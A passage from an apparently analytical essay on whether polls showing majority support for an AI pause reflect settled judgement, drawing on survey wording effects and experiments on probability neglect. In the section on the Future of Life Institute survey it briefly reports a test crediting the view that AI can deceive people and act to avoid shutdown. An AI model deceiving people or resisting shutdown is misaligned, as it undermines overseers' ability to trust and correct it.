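A pause on AI therefore has option value only if people can find out during the pause whether more powerful systems would be safe. Supporters expect to find out through safety research. Wildavsky argued that people make technologies safe by using them, which suggests that such research may not be enough, since some faults may appear only in systems that a pause would stop anyone from building. The example also assumes that nobody else goes ahead in the meantime and that postponing a benefit for one period does no lasting harm, though a delay does irreversible harm to a patient who dies before a cure arrives.

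This reasoning supports a temporary or conditional pause much better than a permanent ban, which sets no date or test for reconsidering the decision. In the table, a ban is closest to never using the technology, which is the worst of the three choices.

### Biases towards too little concern

The psychology that critics cite to explain exaggerated fear can also explain why people underestimate risks. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can recall an example, so they tend to overestimate the risk of a plane crash after one has happened and underestimate the risk of anything that has not happened lately. Sunstein, citing Slovic's work, notes that people who live on flood plains are far less likely to buy insurance if there has been no recent flood. People have no example of human extinction to recall, so they may underestimate that risk too.

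The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky collected several such errors in *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* (2008). One is scope neglect, the failure to respond to a problem's size. In an experiment he described, researchers asked people how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. If people respond to human deaths in the same way, a disaster that kills billions will not worry them much more than one that kills thousands. Yudkowsky also suspected that talk of extinction puts people in a different frame of mind, where they say things about humanity that they would never say about a child they knew.

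He did not think every bias points in this direction. People tend to find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, although each added detail makes the story less likely to be true. A film about a particular machine seizing particular weapons may therefore frighten viewers more than the evidence warrants.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested how people think about human extinction. Their studies involved 2,507 people from the British and American public and British students. The central experiment adapted a puzzle by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Nearly everyone can agree on how to rank these from best to worst. The researchers asked which difference is greater, that between no catastrophe and 80% dying or that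 between 80% and everyone dying.

Parfit thought the second step was much bigger, because it also prevents all the generations that might have followed. Only about 23% of participants agreed with him. The share rose to 44% when the victims were zebras, and to 47% when the catastrophe sterilised people without killing them. About half agreed when reminded to consider the long-term consequences, and more than three quarters did when told that survivors would go on to build a far better world.

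People who give the first answer are not necessarily making a mistake, since they may believe that the deaths of living people matter more than the absence of people who were never born. But if participants firmly believed this, a reminder about the future should have made little difference. Many seem to have focused on the immediate deaths and not thought about the future until someone mentioned it.

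The experiment counts against the idea that the public exaggerates the importance of human extinction compared with other disasters. It suggests that most people give extinction less special weight than Parfit did. The participants did want extinction prevented, so the experiment is not evidence of indifference. It did not measure attitudes to AI or to a pause.

### Good reasons and people's own reasons

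Even if all four arguments are sound, they may have nothing to do with why two thirds of Americans favour a pause. Defenders of public caution still have to show that poll respondents have similar reasons in mind.

The extinction experiment makes it harder to attribute one of the arguments to the public. If most people do not see extinction as uniquely bad until someone prompts them, the loss of humanity's whole future is probably not why they are cautious about AI. They could still care about irreversible harm to people now alive, or about who gets to decide.

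Sunstein raised the same difficulty about Slovic's work. The experimenters gave participants a list of qualities to rate, including control, fairness and consent, rather than asking them to name their own. People who already feared a hazard may have rated it badly on all of them. In one of Slovic's rankings of 90 hazards, smoking came ninth and marijuana 85th. A belief that smoking kills far more people can explain that gap more easily than consent and fairness can.

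He suggested asking people to estimate the deaths from various hazards. If their estimates matched the experts' but they still ranked the hazards differently, values would be the likelier explanation. Nobody has a correct death toll for AI to compare estimates with, so researchers would need other tests. They could ask supporters of a pause for their reasons before offering any list, and then see whether support falls when the stated probability of catastrophe is lower, or when the companies building AI have to answer to the public.

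## The case that poll answers are not settled judgements

The zero-risk and reasonable-caution readings both assume that people who tell a pollster they favour a pause held that view before they were asked. Many may have based their answer on the wording of the question and whatever they had recently heard about AI. Such an answer can be sincere but a poor guide to what the same person would say a month later or if given other options.

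### Answering without a settled view

Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about whether poll answers are settled judgements. Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) drew on a survey that asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Only about 13 in 20 people stayed on the same side from one interview to the next, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

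A simple model shows how few firm opinions may lie behind that figure. Suppose that some people never change sides and everyone else tosses a coin at each interview. If 30% are firm, all of them stay on the same side from one interview to the next, and half of the other 70% do so by chance. Together they make up 65%, or 13 in 20.

Converse found that answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart. If people had been changing their minds for good reasons, the changes should have built up over time. He concluded that most people had no real opinion on the question and were answering almost at random, and he called such answers "non-attitudes". Christopher Achen reanalysed the interviews in 1975 and blamed vague questions more than the people answering them.

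John Zaller offered a gentler explanation in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that most people have a mix of thoughts about a subject, some of them conflicting, and answer from whichever are on their minds when asked. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press in October that his main worry about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up the film *The Terminator* and said he did not know where AI was "going to land". Someone with such mixed thoughts might sincerely answer a question about jobs differently from one about medical research.

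James Fishkin, who invented the Deliberative Poll (in which a random sample discusses an issue before answering), attributes so many people's lack of a settled view to "rational ignorance", a term he takes from the economist Anthony Downs. One voter among more than 100 million has almost no influence over AI policy, so studying it for several evenings has little practical benefit. Theusch said much the same: "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

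People may answer questions about things they know nothing about. When George Bishop and his colleagues asked Cincinnati residents about a fictitious "Public Affairs Act of 1975", about a third gave an opinion.

If Converse's account applies to opinion on a pause, the same people will give different answers at different times, and their answers will have little to do with their other beliefs about AI. Zaller's account implies that support will change with the question's wording and the alternatives offered, and Fishkin's implies that it may change once people have a reason to learn about the subject. The effect of wording is the easiest to check, because pollsters have asked about slowing or stopping AI in many different ways.

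### What the pollsters asked

In the summer of 2025, the polling company Verasight asked the most direct question about a pause. It published the wording and the full range of answers in *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*. A few weeks later, the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 open letter, had 2,000 adults rate several approaches to AI development. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the results.

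In September 2026, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked likely voters about the Sanders-Casar bill. Nine days after the results came out, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The AP-NORC Center (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026) and Pew Research Center (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026) asked only about speed.

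| Pollster and sponsor | Date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, for itself | 30 July–4 August 2025 | 1,509 adults | Support or oppose a "temporary pause on developing AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks", lasting "until stronger regulations are in place" | 67% favour, 16% oppose, 17% not sure |
| Bryson Gillette, for the Future of Life Institute | 29 September–5 October 2025 | 2,000 adults | Support or oppose an "immediate pause until safety is proven" | Just under two thirds support |
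| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026 | Adults | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 63% too quickly, 19% right pace, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
| Data for Progress, reported by Common Dreams | Published 9 September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose temporarily pausing advanced AI and permanently banning superintelligence (paraphrase) | 68% support, 25% oppose |
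| CBS News | Published 18 September 2026 | Americans | Slow or stop AI development (paraphrase) | Americans want to slow it, not stop it |
| AP-NORC, reported by the Associated Press | Published 8 October 2026 | Adults | Is AI developing "too fast", "too slow" or "about right"? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

The two plain questions about a pause set different conditions for ending it. Verasight's pause would last until stronger regulations were in place, which Congress could achieve by passing a law. The Future of Life Institute's would last until someone proved AI safe, which might never happen. Yet almost the same share of people supported each. Perhaps respondents would accept either condition, or perhaps they noticed the word "pause" and gave little thought to the rest.

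Verasight credited the idea of a pause to "some experts" and mentioned no opponents. Only 36% of respondents strongly favoured the pause. Another 31% somewhat favoured it, 11% somewhat opposed it and 17% were not sure, so about 59% either gave a mild answer or took no side. A mild answer can be a considered one, but people might also give one when they first encounter an idea.

The Sanders-Casar question combined two proposals, so the 68% includes an unknown number of people who liked only one of them. Only about 7% took neither side, even though the sponsors had announced the bill just six days before the results appeared. Many respondents probably knew little about it beyond what the pollster told them. Their answers still mean more than answers about a fictitious bill would, because people can judge a real proposal from a description, but they depend heavily on how that description is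 written.

The CBS finding is hard to reconcile with two thirds of the public wanting a pause, since a pause is a temporary stop. The most likely explanation is that many people who support a pause when asked only about that would prefer a slowdown if the pollster offered one.

Wording already mattered in the first polls. In April 2023, soon after the open letter, YouGov found 58–61% support for a pause and 19–23% opposition, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, then asked 2,444 adults a similar question that it tried to make more neutral. It told them that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, whereas YouGov had said more than 1,000 in one version. It also briefly gave the view of leaders who disagreed. By its estimate, 51% of adults supported a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% did not know.

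The neutral wording may not explain the whole difference, because one YouGov version also included a statement of opposition and still drew 60% support. Offering a neutral answer may have lowered the figure too. Rethink Priorities itself warned that the subject was new to most respondents and that such questions could be collecting "pseudo-opinions". It estimated that 72% of adults worried about AI only a little or not at all in daily life. That estimate is now more than three years old, from a time when the public had little experience with the technology.

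### Steady totals and shifting details

Answers about the speed of AI have been fairly steady. In a May–June 2026 survey by YouGov (2026) and the Economist, majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans said that AI was advancing too quickly, and 71% in total said so in response to a similar question earlier in May. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people in March and found that 57% held this view. The lowest recent figure comes from *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026), which reported a September poll where half of voters said "too fast".

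People who were unsure do not seem to have inflated the "too fast" totals. In Pew's poll 16% said they were not sure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked one of the three speeds. If undecided people tended to say "too fast" when they had to choose, AP-NORC's share for that answer should have been much higher than Pew's. It was one point higher, while the shares saying "about right" and "too slow" were eight and six points higher. The polls were months apart, so the comparison is only suggestive.

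Results for subgroups are less stable than the totals. YouGov found that 66% of Republicans thought AI was moving too quickly, but about four months later AP-NORC found that only about half did. Trump had pushed back against slowing AI in the meantime. Zaller's theory would predict that some Republicans took their cue from him, though two polls by different organisations cannot establish that. The age differences are more puzzling, because people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60 in the AP-NORC poll, while adults under 45 were more likely than older adults to think the pace was about right in YouGov's.

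Many people also hold mixed views that a question about speed cannot capture. In the Blue Rose survey, 44% were optimistic about AI's future and 41% were pessimistic, so many of the people who think it is moving too fast must also expect it to turn out well or have no firm expectation. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* argues that multiple-choice questions reduce this ambivalence to a single figure. Slingshot sells open-ended interviews as the alternative, so it has an interest in making this argument, but the Blue Rose numbers support it.

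Some respondents in the Future of Life Institute's survey supported approaches that contradict each other. Among those who work in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development, and at least as many supported heavily regulated development, which was the group's most popular approach. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so some people must have supported both. Knowing about the technology therefore does not guarantee a consistent opinion on what to do about it.

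### The AI Policy Institute's forced choices

Asking people to support or oppose a pause leaves them to imagine the alternative. A forced choice names it. The AI Policy Institute, an American research group that favours public oversight of AI, put a series of forced choices to 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the questions in full. Three of them paired off the following options:

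- **No regulation.** AI systems face no regulatory requirements, and responsibility for illegal activity falls entirely on users.
- **Guardrails.** Companies must build safety and security measures into their most advanced models, including guardrails that prevent AI from evading human control or helping to make bioweapons.
- **Ban.** Building systems more powerful than today's becomes illegal "for the time being", until further research proves that they would be safe.

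The ban is really a conditional pause, so the label "Ban" may have put off some people who would have accepted the same policy under a milder name.

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Guardrails or ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |

Support for the same ban was 63% when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when it was guardrails. At most 21% of respondents can have chosen the ban both times, so at least 42%, two thirds of those who had backed it over no regulation, did not choose it over guardrails. Even if all the "not sure" answers to the second question came from this group, at least 29% of respondents switched from the ban to guardrails. Support fell sharply among Democrats (73% to 26%), Republicans (56% to 18%) and independents (60% to 19%).

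In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it, and 8% disagreed. Taken literally, that is support for a conditional pause on smarter-than-human AI. Yet 66% preferred guardrails to the ban, so at least 48% of respondents (82% + 66% − 100%) both agreed with the statement and preferred guardrails.

One possible cause is agreement bias, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. In a well-known example from Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser's *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), about 60% of one group agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 57% of a similar group agreed that social conditions were more to blame. Those shares add up to 117%, so roughly 17% of people would apparently have agreed with whichever statement they were given.

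The AI Policy Institute's statement about control was one of three consecutive statements favouring more control of AI, and between 82% and 86% of respondents agreed with each. A bias as large as the one in the crime example would reduce the 82% to about 65%, still a clear majority. The institute could have measured the bias by asking half the sample whether companies should be free to build such systems before showing they can control them. Agreement bias cannot explain the answers to the forced-choice questions, though, because those questions contain no statement to agree with.

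The guardrails option also had an unfair advantage, because its description promised to deal with bioweapons and loss of control but did not mention expense, delay or the chance that the guardrails would fail. Anyone who believed the description had no reason to choose a ban. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) says that these central questions "presented regulation with the counterargument attached", but the three questions only described each policy. Other questions in the survey did quote critics who warned of slower innovation or too much government influence.

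The no-regulation option had the opposite problem. It held customers, rather than AI companies, responsible for any crimes, which few people would find attractive. Some of the 63% who picked the ban may have been rejecting that arrangement, not supporting a halt.

Questions about data centres followed the same pattern, with a smaller effect. When the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, 57% wanted to keep new ones out of their community. That fell to 38% when the alternative was data centres with guardrails, which in this case included retraining for workers. The drop was 19 points, compared with 42 points for support for the ban on more powerful AI. People may have firmer views about a building near their home, and rules for AI would not make it quieter or reduce its electricity use.

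The answers could also reflect consistent preferences. Someone who prefers guardrails to a ban, and a ban to no regulation, would choose as the majority did in all three questions. The same person could also agree with the statement about control, because the guardrails are supposed to keep AI from evading control. The statement also concerned AI smarter than humans, while the ban covered anything more powerful than today's systems. Someone could reasonably want companies to build the next model but stop before they reach superintelligence.

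For people with these preferences, support for a pause depends on what else the government is doing. The institute similarly wrote that the 63% reads like "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition". Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, so for now the choice between a ban and no regulation is arguably closer to the real one. If Congress were about to pass binding safety standards, the 21% would be the better guide.

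All three causes are probably at work. Agreement bias may have raised the 82% somewhat, and the attractive description of the guardrails may have made support for the ban fall further than it would in a debate where opponents pointed out what guardrails cost or where they might fail. Neither effect shows that the underlying preference isn't real. To separate the three causes, the institute could describe the guardrails as costly or unproven to a random half of the sample, and ask the same people again some months later.

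The sample has weaknesses. Respondents came from opt-in web panels, whose members volunteer for surveys, and the institute kept people who failed attention checks but gave them less weight. Its stated 4.2-point margin of error does not account for differences between volunteers and other voters. This matters more for the individual percentages than for the gap between them, because the same people answered both questions about the ban.

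The sponsor, the AI Policy Institute, also has aims of its own. *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* describes the institute's mission as educating policymakers and the public about "the urgent need for public oversight of AI" to reduce catastrophic risks from superintelligence, and the institute has a sister organisation that lobbies for policies. That mission gives it a motive to make regulation sound appealing, and it wrote the description of the guardrails. To its credit, it published every question in full, so others can see the problem.

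### Majorities for caution across wordings

Defenders of the polls can reply that a majority supports caution even when the wording changes. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,330 adult citizens and found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents held this view. Support for caution is similar in polls that mention a drawback. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% preferred slow development even if it delayed breakthroughs, and about 8 in 10 voters told Fox News that they preferred a careful approach to a rapid one meant to stay ahead of countries like China.

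In a 2025 survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, respondents heard an argument against AI regulation before they decided. They were receptive to the claim that regulation could harm innovation, but majorities of both parties still favoured all five proposals for domestic regulation.

Random answering does not easily explain majorities this lopsided, because people who answer at random should split about evenly between support and opposition. Verasight found only 16% opposed to a pause. Even if all of them were guessing, another 16% would have guessed in favour, which leaves 51% who favoured a pause for some reason other than chance. The same calculation leaves 43% for the Sanders-Casar bill and 26% for the more neutral question that Rethink Priorities asked in 2023.

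The calculation works if people without a firm view answer at random, as Converse argued, but not if Zaller's account is right. On that account, if a question mentions experts who want a pause and none who oppose it, these people will lean towards yes instead of splitting evenly.

There is also some evidence that people's answers are consistent with their other beliefs about AI. Rethink Priorities found that people were more likely to support a pause if they worried more about AI, expected more harm from it or thought it more likely to cause human extinction within 50 years. People who clearly expected AI to do more good than harm were especially likely to oppose a pause. Pure guesses would not correlate with other beliefs in this way, although respondents could also have made their answers consistent while taking the survey.

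Bryson Gillette's survey tested what people knew about AI by asking which of 16 things it could already do. Only 24% of respondents got at least 12 right, and 15% got no more than seven. The high scorers were more worried than the low scorers, which is the opposite of what we would expect if ignorance were behind the public's caution. Among high scorers, 79% called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers.

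The test may account for part of that gap. Respondents got credit for answering that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so someone alarmed about AI would have scored better without knowing more about it.

Support for a pause did not follow the same pattern. Low scorers ranked an immediate pause second, after heavy regulation, while 39% of them supported unrestricted development. High scorers ranked regulation like that for medicines first, and a pause was not in their top three. Many of them may still have supported one, since respondents could back as many approaches as they liked. But the better-informed group, though more worried about AI, preferred regulating it to halting it. Most voters also chose regulation over a halt when the AI Policy Institute gave them the option.

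## Whether fear makes people ignore probability

Polls on pausing AI do not show whether supporters would change their minds if they thought a catastrophe was less likely. If the zero-risk reading is right, most would not, because fear makes them neglect probability. Psychologists have tested that idea mainly with electric shocks, contaminated water and the side effects of medicines.

### Paying to avoid a shock

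The best-known experiment is in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001). Some participants imagined a study that carried a chance of a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock", and others imagined one that carried a chance of losing $20. Each person was told a single probability and named the most they would pay to avoid the study. When the shock was certain, the median offer was $19.86, so the typical participant found it about as bad as losing $20.

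| Chance of the bad outcome | Expected loss, counting the shock as $20 | Median offer to avoid losing $20 | Median offer to avoid the shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.20 | $1 | $7 |
| 99% | $19.80 | $18 | $10 |

As the chance rose from 1% to 99%, participants offered 18 times as much to avoid losing $20, but less than 50% more to avoid the shock. They would pay 35 times the expected loss to avoid an unlikely shock, but only about half the expected loss to avoid a nearly certain one. They were therefore too cautious about the small risk and not cautious enough about the large one. Zeckhauser and Sunstein focus mainly on overreaction, but concede in a footnote that neglecting probability also leads people to do too little about likely dangers.

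### Arsenic in drinking water

Sunstein tested whether a vivid description would have a similar effect on a risk that regulators actually face. He asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in their drinking water. The risk was either 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 100,000. Some students read only that it was a risk of cancer, while others read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful". They chose from seven options ranging from $0 to "$800 or more". In 2008, he and Zeckhauser repeated the experiment with 67 students at Harvard Law School.

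| Students and description | Mean offer, 1 in 1,000,000 | Mean offer, 1 in 100,000 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, plain | $71 | $194 | 2.7 times |
| Chicago, vivid | $133 | $241 | 1.8 times |
| Harvard, plain | $59 | $241 | 4.1 times |
| Harvard, vivid | $212 | $250 | 1.2 times |

Standard economic theory predicts that people will pay roughly ten times as much to remove a risk that is ten times as large. No group came close to that ratio, but at both schools the students who read the vivid description responded less to the change in risk. The difference between the two descriptions was not statistically significant at Chicago. Zeckhauser and Sunstein report that it was highly significant at Harvard, though each group had only 13 to 20 students, so one or two answers of $800 could change the average a lot.

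Even the plain description may have frightened people. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010) note in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* that the word "cancer" itself inspires dread. That could be one reason the students who read the plain description also fell well short of a tenfold increase.

### A 1% chance and a certainty

At Harvard, Zeckhauser and Sunstein also asked 70 students how much they would demand to accept a painful but harmless shock. If a student's price was below an amount set by the experimenters, the student would receive that amount and face the shock, so nobody could gain by naming a false price. The shock was either certain or had a 1% chance of happening, and it would come either after class or a year later.

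| Timing of the shock | 1% chance: median (mean) | Certain: median (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| After class | $50 ($661) | $50 ($1,283) |
| A year later | $50 ($824) | $100 ($1,966) |

Neither difference between a 1% chance and a certainty was statistically significant, and Zeckhauser and Sunstein concluded that students wanted no more money for a shock a hundred times as likely. The data don't quite support that conclusion, because the average price was about twice as high when the shock was certain, and a real twofold difference could easily fail to reach significance in groups of 12 to 23 people with such scattered answers. Still, the increase was far less than a hundredfold, so the students' response to probability was weak at best.

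The study also had no comparison group facing a loss of money, so it cannot show that fear was responsible. Some students may have had a minimum price for agreeing to anything involving electric shocks. The researchers had expected a year of anxious waiting to raise the price, but it made no significant difference.

### Small numbers without fear

People often respond weakly to differences between small probabilities, even when nothing frightening is involved. Sunstein cites work by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues, who found that people would pay about the same for insurance against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10 million. Each person saw only one figure, and most people have no sense of whether 1 in 1 million is a high risk. But in a 1985 survey that showed respondents several probabilities of death, over 40% still offered the same amount to reduce each risk.

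A flat response to tiny probabilities is therefore poor evidence of fear. Better evidence comes from studies that vary both the emotion and the odds. In a study by Peter Sandman and colleagues, people responded the same way to a 1-in-100,000 and a 1-in-1,000,000 risk from nuclear waste, but distinguished between different risks from radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into basements from the ground. When the two hazards posed the same risk, people saw nuclear waste as much more threatening and were more willing to act against it. This gap was about as large as the effect of a 4,000-fold difference in risk. It shrank to the equivalent of about a 2,000-fold difference when the researchers compared the risk with everyday ones.

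Fairness might explain why people would act sooner against a company's waste than against a naturally occurring gas. It does not explain as well why they would also see the waste as a greater threat when the odds of harm are the same.

Feelings may also respond less to probability than decisions do. In studies where volunteers waited for a shock, its stated strength affected their bodily reactions, but its probability did not. In another study, people offered less for investments that were more likely to lose money, yet their reported worry hardly changed with the odds. If this is true of AI, people's answers about how worried they are will reveal less about the odds they have in mind than their answers about what they would do.

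### Overweighting or neglect

Rottenstreich and Hsee explained their results with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles. In this theory, people multiply the value of each outcome by a "decision weight" instead of its probability, giving small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. Rottenstreich and Hsee proposed that emotional outcomes make this distortion stronger, but they did not conclude that people ignore probability.

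Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015), in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, used this version of the weighting function:

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

Here p is the probability and w(p) is its decision weight. The parameter γ (gamma) measures how sensitive a person is to differences in probability, and a lower value flattens the middle of the curve. The parameter δ (delta) raises or lowers the whole curve. If both equal 1, the weight equals the probability.

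For money losses, the average estimates among participants in one condition of their experiment were γ = 0.49 and δ = 1.72. For a 1% chance of loss, p^γ is 0.105 and (1 − p)^γ is 0.995, which gives

w(0.01) = (1.72 × 0.105) / (1.72 × 0.105 + 0.995) ≈ 0.15.

A 1% chance of losing money therefore counts as if it were about 15%. For side effects of medicines, the same people's averages were γ = 0.34 and δ = 5.58, so a 1% chance counts as if it were 54%.

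| Actual chance | Weight for money losses | Weight for side effects |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| 99% | 0.94 | 0.96 |

These weights are illustrative, because individuals varied widely and estimates differ between studies. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, which used a slightly different formula, give a 1% chance of losing money a weight of only about 0.04.

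According to Sunstein, strong emotion makes people ignore probability altogether when they decide. The simplest formal version of this is the minimax rule (maximin applied to losses), under which a person compares only the worst outcome of each option.

People who overweight small probabilities will still pay more to avoid a more likely danger, and will accept a worse outcome once it becomes unlikely enough, while people who neglect probability will do neither. The shock prices only partly fit neglect. The small rise from $7 to $10 fits, but the median offer almost doubled, to $19.86, when the chance went from 99% to 100%. Prospect theory predicts a jump there because its weighting curve is steepest near the ends, though a jump this large is hard to fit with any smooth curve.

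Neglect and overweighting often predict the same choice. Suppose someone would pay 15 Swiss francs to avoid a fever and 20 francs to avoid diarrhoea, and must choose between a medicine with a 15% chance of fever and one with a 10% chance of diarrhoea. The expected losses are 2.25 and 2 francs, so a person going by expected value would risk the diarrhoea. Someone using the minimax rule would risk the fever, because it is the milder outcome. Someone with the average weights for side effects in the table would also risk the fever, because 10% and 15% feel almost the same to that person. To tell neglect from overweighting, researchers need many choices from each person, including some with extreme probabilities.

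### The tests in Basel

Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, ran three studies with students at the University of Basel. In two of them, students first said how much they would pay to avoid each of 12 side effects, from fatigue to memory loss. They then made 13 choices between medicines with different side effects and probabilities. They also made the same 13 choices with each side effect replaced by losing the sum they had named for it. Students reversed 46% of their choices between the two sets in one study and 43% in the other. The remaining study used pleasant hotel extras, such as a sea view, instead of side effects.

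The researchers then worked out which rule best matched each student's choices.

| Study | Choices about money: expected value / ignoring probability | Emotional choices: expected value / ignoring probability |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects, 40 students | 60% / 5% | 30% / 45% |
| Hotel extras, 80 students | 94% / 4% | 59% / 39% |
| Side effects, 96 students | 73% / 21% | 20% / 76% |

The last study also recorded what the students looked at, by hiding each outcome and probability behind a box they had to click. For each choice about money, they clicked on outcomes 5.6 times and probabilities 5.5 times. For side effects, they clicked less often, 4.5 times on outcomes and 4.0 on probabilities. Even the students whose choices best matched minimax looked up probabilities about 4.4 times per choice, compared with 5.2 for those who followed expected value. The minimax students evidently saw the probabilities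 but gave them little or no weight.

Thirteen choices were too few to fit a weighting function to each student. When Pachur and colleagues pooled the emotional choices, prospect theory and the rules that ignore probability fitted about equally well. Some students classified as ignoring probability may therefore have been overweighting small chances.

Suter and colleagues addressed this problem with 82 students, who each made 44 choices about side effects and 44 matching choices about money, with probabilities ranging from 0.3% to 98%. Among the 42 students who saw the side effects without prices, prospect theory best described 95% when the choices were about money, and minimax described none. When they chose between side effects, prospect theory best described 29% and minimax 31%. Neither rule described the other 40% better than chance.

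This is the most direct evidence that emotion can make people ignore probability when making a decision. But fewer than a third of the students behaved as the minimax rule predicts, which suggests that most people do not ignore probability, or at least not consistently. Suter and colleagues tried to account for the rest with a model in which everyone combines an emotional response that ignores probability with a calculation that uses it. The estimated weight on the emotional response was higher for side effects than for money (0.44 compared with 0.20), but the combined model left just as many students unexplained.

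These students may not have felt much fear. They rated how upset each outcome would make them on a scale from 1 to 10, and the averages were 6.3 for side effects and 5.7 for the matching sums of money. The German verb in the question, *sich ärgern*, means to be upset, angry or annoyed. Pachur and colleagues cite evidence that such ratings rise and fall with fear and other negative emotions, but worrying about possible insomnia is much milder than terror. If such a small difference in ratings is enough to change how people choose, real fear might have a larger effect. Alternatively, something other than emotion may cause part of the effect.

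### Is it fear, or the lack of a price?

McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010) suggested in *Valuing Money and Things* that people may respond less to probability whenever an outcome has no price, whether or not it frightens them. People can easily multiply $20 by 1%, but they can't multiply an electric shock by 1% until they decide what the shock is worth. In one experiment, participants first put a money value on a consumer item. They were then as sensitive to probability when valuing a lottery for the item as when valuing a lottery for cash.

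Suter and colleagues tested this by showing the other 40 students their own price beside each side effect, such as a 15% chance of "fever (15 Sfr)". The prices made no significant difference. Minimax best described 22.5% of these students and prospect theory 32.5%, much as before. This suggests that the lack of a price isn't the main cause of the effect for side effects, but it doesn't rule that out, since students can see a price without using it. Consumer goods may also be less emotional than illness.

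According to *Feeling the numbers* (2014), people are less sensitive to the probability of winning a $100 voucher when it is for a romantic dinner than when it is for an electricity bill. The difficulty of pricing the prizes cannot easily explain this difference, because both vouchers are for $100.

Suter and colleagues also compared strong and mild emotions within each kind of choice. Sensitivity to probability (γ) was 0.23 for the more upsetting money losses and 0.42 for the less upsetting ones. For side effects, it was 0.22 and 0.29, respectively. These results support the idea that emotion reduces sensitivity to probability, but the more upsetting money losses were also much larger (a median of 200 francs, compared with 15).

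Limited mental capacity does not seem to be the reason either. *Does Time Pressure Alter the Affect Gap in Risky Choice?* concludes that cognitive constraints do not drive the difference between emotional and monetary choices. In a more recent talk, *An affect-based computational framework for modeling risky choice with nonmonetary outcomes*, Pachur suggested that prospect theory fits nonmonetary choices poorly because it leaves out emotion, and proposed models that include it.

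### Replications

The replication record is mixed. Rottenstreich and Hsee also found that people preferred a less emotional prize, such as cash, when either prize was certain, but a more emotional one, such as a kiss from a film star, when the chance of winning was low. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), a project in which many laboratories repeated published experiments, instead found a tiny effect in the opposite direction, with an odds ratio of 0.87. At that ratio, if half of the participants chose the emotional prize when it was certain, about 47% would choose it when it was unlikely. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists this as the only attempt to repeat the 2001 study and records it as a failure.

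The replication tested attractive prizes, not how much people would pay to avoid a shock, so it does not refute the result most relevant to fear. However, it weakens the general theory behind that result.

*A shocking experiment*, which used real electric shocks, is harder to reconcile with the shock prices. Its participants chose between lotteries that could end in a shock, and they distorted probabilities about as much as people in earlier studies had when they faced losses of money. If fear of pain flattened the weighting curve, they should have been noticeably less sensitive to probability. This comparison is less precise than the one in the Basel studies because it was with other people in other experiments. The Basel studies compared the same students' choices about money and side effects, though the students only imagined the side effects.

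According to Makani et al. (2024), several other laboratory studies, including one from 2019, have found that people make worse decisions when outcomes are emotional. On balance, emotion probably weakens people's response to probability in many imagined choices, but there is much less support for the claim that it usually removes the response altogether.

### What carries over to AI

The laboratory participants were given exact odds, so a student who disregarded the difference between 10% and 15% was ignoring available information. People answering a poll about AI don't have exact odds. If they focus on the worst outcome because nobody can supply a reliable probability, they are using a rule that Sunstein thought reasonable in such cases.

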